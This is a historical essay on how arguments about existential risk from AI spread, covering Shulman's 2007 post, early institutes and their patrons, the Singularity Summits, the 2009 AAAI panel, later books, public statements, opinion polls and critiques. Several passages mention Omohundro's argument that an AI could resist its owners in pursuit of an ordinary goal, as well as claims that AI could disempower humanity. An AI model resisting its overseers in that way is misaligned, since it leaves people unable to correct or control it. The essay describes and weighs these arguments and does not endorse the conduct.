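Carl Shulman addressed people with much lower estimates in a 2007 post to fellow utilitarians. A commenter on the forum awful.systems, blakestacey, who found the post "hilarious", later reproduced much of it. Shulman wrote that after years of study he had concluded that an AI with badly specified goals was the dominant existential risk. He planned to earn a large income and spend most of it on the problem. He argued that even readers with "a very low initial estimate" of the chance of AI in the coming decades should put significant effort into learning more, though he didn't ask them to follow his plan straight away.

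It can be worth investigating an unlikely risk even when it isn't yet worth giving money to reduce it. Suppose someone plans to give away $100,000, which would save 20 lives if spent on mosquito nets. They think there is a 1 per cent chance that the same money would save 1,000 lives if it went to AI safety work. Giving to AI safety would then save 10 lives on average, so they should buy nets. But suppose they could settle the question with a month's reading, which would cost $2,000 they would otherwise have given. There is a 1 per cent chance that the reading would lead them to save 1,000 lives instead of 20, an average gain of 9.8 lives. The $2,000 would have saved only 0.4 of a life if spent on nets, so they should read first.

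This argument works only if the first estimate is low but not tiny. At 1 in a million, the average gain from reading is about a thousandth of a life, and the money should go to the nets instead. Making the possible payoff a million times larger to rescue the argument repeats the mugger's reasoning, and the mugger could use it to demand a month of everyone's time as easily as five dollars. In addition to appealing to a larger payoff, Shulman claimed that an AI disaster was much more likely than an asteroid impact, and he pointed to the human brain as proof that intelligence can arise from matter.

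The reading must also be able to change the reader's mind in either direction. If it has only a 1 in 20 chance of settling the question, the gain falls to 0.49 of a life and barely justifies the time spent reading. Shulman recommended starting with Yudkowsky's two chapters, on cognitive biases and on AI, and gave his own "assurance" that the effort was worthwhile. A reader called gaverick, probably the Jason Gaverick Matheny who had worked out the price of asteroid defence, was inclined to agree but asked for something more rigorous. He explained that when he forwarded Yudkowsky's writings to other people, "their informality fails to impress". Shulman referred him to Bostrom and Kurzweil. Nearly all the detailed work on the subject came from people who already took superintelligence seriously, so a sceptic who followed Shulman's advice in 2007 would have read mostly one side.

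## How the arguments reached the public

When Shulman urged his readers in 2007 to find out more about AI, the chapters he recommended existed only as drafts. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, warned the European Parliament about the "risk of extinction from AI". This wider audience is evidence for the early writers' arguments only if people accepted them for good reasons, and rich patrons or a dramatic story can also spread an idea. Many people who have heard of the danger also don't believe in it.

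Joy's essay made news in 2000, and Wired covered Yudkowsky's plans for a Friendly AI the next year. But press interest in a strange idea soon fades unless someone has the time and money to keep working on it.

### Two small institutes

Bostrom found the money for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. James Martin, who had grown rich from writing and lecturing about computers, gave the university over £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, legend has it that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors, though the details are now unclear. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the institute's share at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2 per cent of the gift.

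Anders Sandberg, who was a researcher at the institute, recalls that it began as a three-year project with only three paid researchers besides Bostrom. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was paying for it. AI became one of their main subjects only around 2011.

Even so, the institute made the arguments more respectable. It started Overcoming Bias in 2006, and in 2008 it held the conference on global catastrophic risks where Sandberg and Bostrom carried out their survey. Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* the same year, with Yudkowsky's two chapters alongside others on familiar dangers such as nuclear war. Shulman's correspondent had complained that Yudkowsky's informal writings failed to impress people. People are more willing to read a chapter published by a university press, whether or not it is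 correct.

The Singularity Institute depended on a different kind of patron, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal. The institute moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and that December Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the challenge succeeded within two months, so the institute raised about $200,000 altogether. Thiel also joined its board of advisers. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on Fight Aging!, said his name mattered as much as his money, because wealthy people thought he had an excellent sense of where technology was going. According to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007), he backed another matching challenge in May 2007, for $400,000, which the institute announced with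 a ten-minute video.

These were still tiny organisations. In 2009 the Singularity Institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than Thiel had given in the first challenge.

### Kurzweil and the Singularity Summits

Kurzweil reached far more people than either institute. His book *The Singularity Is Near* became a bestseller in 2005, and he gave the keynote speech at the first Singularity Summit, a free one-day event at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The auditorium had about 1,800 seats, according to *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006).

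Kurzweil's audience heard at least as much about hope as about danger. In the press release that Yudkowsky forwarded to SL4 (*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006), Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. The organisers gave each speaker a question. Kurzweil's was partly about how people would stay in control, and Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. But Bostrom's was whether superintelligence would reduce other existential risks, such as a war fought with nanotechnology. In his book's chapter on the dangers of new technologies, Kurzweil admitted that nothing could give absolute protection against advanced AI, but he trusted an open market to build machines that reflect human values.

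The conference took place every year until 2012, after which the institute sold it. More than 600 people attended in 2010, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* gives over 800 as the typical figure. At 800 per conference, seven conferences would have drawn 5,600 people, or fewer if some came more than once. The audience was small, but it included investors, scientists and journalists who could spread the ideas.

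### The AAAI panel

By 2008 the subject had attracted enough attention for AI researchers to respond. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading computer scientists to consider the long-term future of their field. They discussed it by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering DNA.

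One of the panel's three groups examined popular fears about AI and earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted researchers to pay more attention to practical problems they could already work on. The other groups discussed privacy, criminals who might build AI into computer viruses, and who should pay when an autonomous machine does harm.

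The panel's scepticism deserves weight because its members knew the technology far better than most of the people who were worried, and had watched their field fall short of its promises for decades. Horvitz and Selman described its progress as "relatively graceful" and noted that AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden advance and had already stopped some of their experiments, but nothing comparable had happened in AI.

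But the interim report contains little argument. Some panellists wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to estimate how likely one was, so the advice to reassure the public looks premature. The co-chairs traced fears of catastrophe to novels and films about robots, and cited Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film based on it as a sign of growing public concern. They did not discuss Omohundro's argument that a machine could resist its owners in order to achieve an ordinary goal. The panel also wanted better methods for understanding and checking what complex systems might do, which would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion is possible.

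Not every panellist was sceptical. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported a conversation with one of them, David McAllester, in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester was certain that machines would eventually outthink people and thought they might do so within a couple of decades. His view was far from the panel's general view, though it was not a prediction of disaster.

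In July 2009, shortly before the interim report came out, The New York Times ran a front-page story about the panel under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Fortnow thought it read a bit like bad science fiction. The panel had wanted to calm the public, but many more people must have seen the headline than read the report.

Specialists continued to discuss the subject. In December 2009 the third edition of a standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, mentioned Friendly AI and Yudkowsky for the first time. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the panel as the origin of the study of that name, which is meant to examine the effects of AI for a century.

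### Two books and a one-sentence statement

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and was a bestseller. Funding followed, and by the end of the decade the Future of Humanity Institute had about 40 staff. It got on much less well with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, by which time other organisations had taken up its work.

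The most publicity came in 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT had made AI an everyday topic. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A statement from the Center for AI Safety then urged the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe the political effects, including von der Leyen's speech and a California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have made AI companies responsible for preventing catastrophes.

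The statement was one sentence long and gave no probability or reason, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 90 per cent could both sign it. It therefore shows that many experts accepted something like Bostrom's fallback argument, that even a small chance of extinction deserves serious attention, but not that they accepted Good's intelligence explosion, Omohundro's drives or a fast takeoff.

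*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, made a much stronger claim than the 2023 statement. Yudkowsky wrote it with Nate Soares, who led the former Singularity Institute from 2015 to 2023, and it also became a bestseller. In 2006 Yudkowsky had wanted researchers to find one design they could trust. By 2025 he thought that nobody knew how to make such a design, and that building a superintelligence by anything like current methods would kill everyone.

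### Hearing about the risk and believing in it

Sales and headlines are a poor measure of belief, because people can read about an idea and still doubt it, as the AAAI panel did with the intelligence explosion. Opinion polls are better, but their results depend heavily on the question asked.

In June 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities showed the one-sentence statement to about 2,400 American adults, and more than half agreed with it. When the same survey asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, about two in five chose nuclear war and fewer than one in twenty chose AI. Many people would evidently call AI a priority without thinking it the greatest danger.

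In 2025, YouGov polls of about a thousand American adults each found that around four in ten were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The Pew Research Center put a broader question to about 5,000 American adults that June. Half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and one in ten were more excited than concerned.

Pew's question didn't mention extinction, so someone who worries only about losing a job to AI would give the same answer as Yudkowsky. YouGov's question is closer to the early arguments, but it still measures worry, not probability. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 2 per cent chance could reasonably be very concerned, so these figures don't show how many Americans think a catastrophe is likely.

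### Persuasion, money or better machines

Some people changed their minds after studying the arguments. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, questioning whether its speculative research could achieve anything measurable. Open Philanthropy, a funder that he later helped to found, gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 and millions more in the following years. It may have had several reasons for making these grants, but it probably considered the problem real.

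The strength of the arguments alone can't explain when they reached the public. Good had described an intelligence explosion by 1965, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro had published most of their arguments about AI goals by 2008. Between 2014 and 2023, the audience grew greatly while the arguments changed much less. Most of the AAAI panel also remained unpersuaded, though its members were well qualified to judge the arguments.

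Another explanation is that a few rich people paid to spread the ideas. Each amount in this table is for a single grant or challenge, except the Martin money, which covers several years.

| Years | Recipient | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | Singularity Institute | Thiel, matching other donations | up to $100,000 |
| 2006–2012 | Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford's Martin School | £1.3 million |
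| 2007 | Singularity Institute | Matching challenge backed by Thiel | $400,000 |
| 2010–2011 | Singularity Institute | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, matching other donations | up to $125,000 |
| 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (its new name) | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million |
| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |
| 2020 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Open Philanthropy | $7.7 million over two years |

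The people involved also knew one another well. Bostrom advised the Singularity Institute, and Hanson was an associate of Bostrom's institute. Thiel spoke at the first Singularity Summit, helped moderate it, and co-sponsored it through his investment fund. Many of the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows had discovered it through LessWrong, and at least four of its major donors in 2013 first found it through a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky had been publishing online. The same few people were often behind the different organisations raising the alarm, though an outsider might have thought the organisations had reached their views independently.

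Money mattered because it let people work on AI risk full-time when universities and governments showed little interest. But the largest grants arrived after *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller, so they can't have caused its success. Thiel also supported many other unusual causes. In late 2010 he presented eight organisations to about 200 wealthy guests and offered to match their donations, according to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*. The eight included the Singularity Institute and the Seasteading Institute, which wants people to found new societies on the ocean. Both had the same patron and audience that evening, but only AI risk went on to feature in speeches by heads of government and in international summits, so something besides patronage must have made the difference.

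The most obvious explanation is progress in AI itself. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, and he thought the main reason was that machines were finally beginning to see and hear. The driverless car Stanley had driven around "blind" in 2005, he said, but by the time of his talk researchers could connect working perception to the planning and reasoning methods they had been developing for decades. Neural networks had made this possible, and he admitted that many researchers had given up on them and had not expected them to succeed.

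Selman's account is valuable because it describes one group over time. Researchers in 2014 had access to much the same arguments as in 2009, but they had seen better machines. However, the account is one man's recollection, not a survey, and his slides appear on the Future of Life Institute's website, whose audience probably shared his concern. He also mentioned strong interest from companies such as Google and Facebook, which brought money into the field on a new scale.

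Progress in AI therefore best explains when the public became interested, while the patrons' support explains why people had developed arguments ready by then. A conversation with ChatGPT is a good reason to take the arrival of very capable AI more seriously, but it doesn't show that such a machine would have dangerous goals or that people would fail to control it. Some of those who became worried in 2023 may have accepted these further claims mainly because very capable AI had come to seem so plausible.

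### Gebru and Torres on the movement's roots

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres objected in 2024 to the ideas that these networks share. They grouped transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism together as the "TESCREAL bundle", named after their initials. They traced these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argued that the same ideology motivates both people who race to build very powerful AI and people who warn that it could kill everyone, and that this ideology draws attention away from the harm AI companies already do.

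This history is partly accurate. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky met through the Extropians list, and a transhumanist student group co-sponsored the first Singularity Summit. The criticism is also strong on values, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on his hopes for a "posthuman" future.

Pointing out that worried people were transhumanists is a much weaker objection to the claim that a badly designed machine could kill people. Good warned of extermination in 1959, long before the Extropians existed, and Joy was appalled by Kurzweil's hopes of merging with machines. Posner and Rees did not belong to transhumanist groups either. Even if every worried person had been a transhumanist, critics would still need to show which step of the argument was false, just as Yudkowsky could not refute his opponents by pointing out their biases.

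Grouping so many movements together can also hide disagreements. Bareis and colleagues write that the ties between Thiel, the investor Marc Andreessen and the American vice-president JD Vance helped put existential risk at the centre of American policy. But Andreessen has ridiculed the idea that AI will kill everyone, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

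### The assumptions in 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues studied academic papers on AI and existential risk in more detail, to find out what the papers took for granted. In September 2024 they searched two large databases for peer-reviewed papers on the subject. They found 233 results, removed duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject, and read the remaining 81 closely. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

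Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, and that some assumed, usually without explaining how, that machines would become conscious or aware of their own mortality. They object that it is unclear why a program would become conscious just by getting better at its tasks. This is a fair criticism of the papers that rely on consciousness, but the best-known arguments don't depend on it. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, could resist its owners without having feelings.

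The researchers also distrusted the many dates and probabilities in the papers. One paper gave a 5 per cent chance that AI of human ability would arrive within a few years, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses seem objective and give authority to whoever produces them. Bostrom's unsupported figure of 25 per cent is a good example. But a writer who calls a catastrophe "implausible" is also making an estimate, and a vague estimate is harder to check. Good estimated that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century, and because he gave a date, readers can now see that he was wrong.

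Their most useful finding is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data, electricity, investment and politics on which AI depends. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the exceptions, argued that self-improvement would run into physical limits and a shortage of resources, and that claims of an intelligence explosion need extraordinary evidence. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff has to explain where the extra computing power will come from, or why the AI won't need it.

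But people outside these databases had been discussing that question for years. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the subject, so a survey of journal articles will miss many of its better arguments and many of its worse ones. Hanson argued in 2008 that no project could race ahead alone because it would depend on the rest of the economy. Bareis and colleagues cite his book with Yudkowsky for the view that advanced AI depends mainly on one unprecedented idea. That was roughly Yudkowsky's position, which Hanson spent much of the debate attacking. An unstated assumption may also be true. Companies have since found the money and chips to build far larger systems than those of 2008, although that doesn't prove they can continue.

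Like Gebru and Torres, Bareis and colleagues worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems, such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments couldn't measure the effect on parliaments or research councils, where time or money spent on one danger is no longer available for another.
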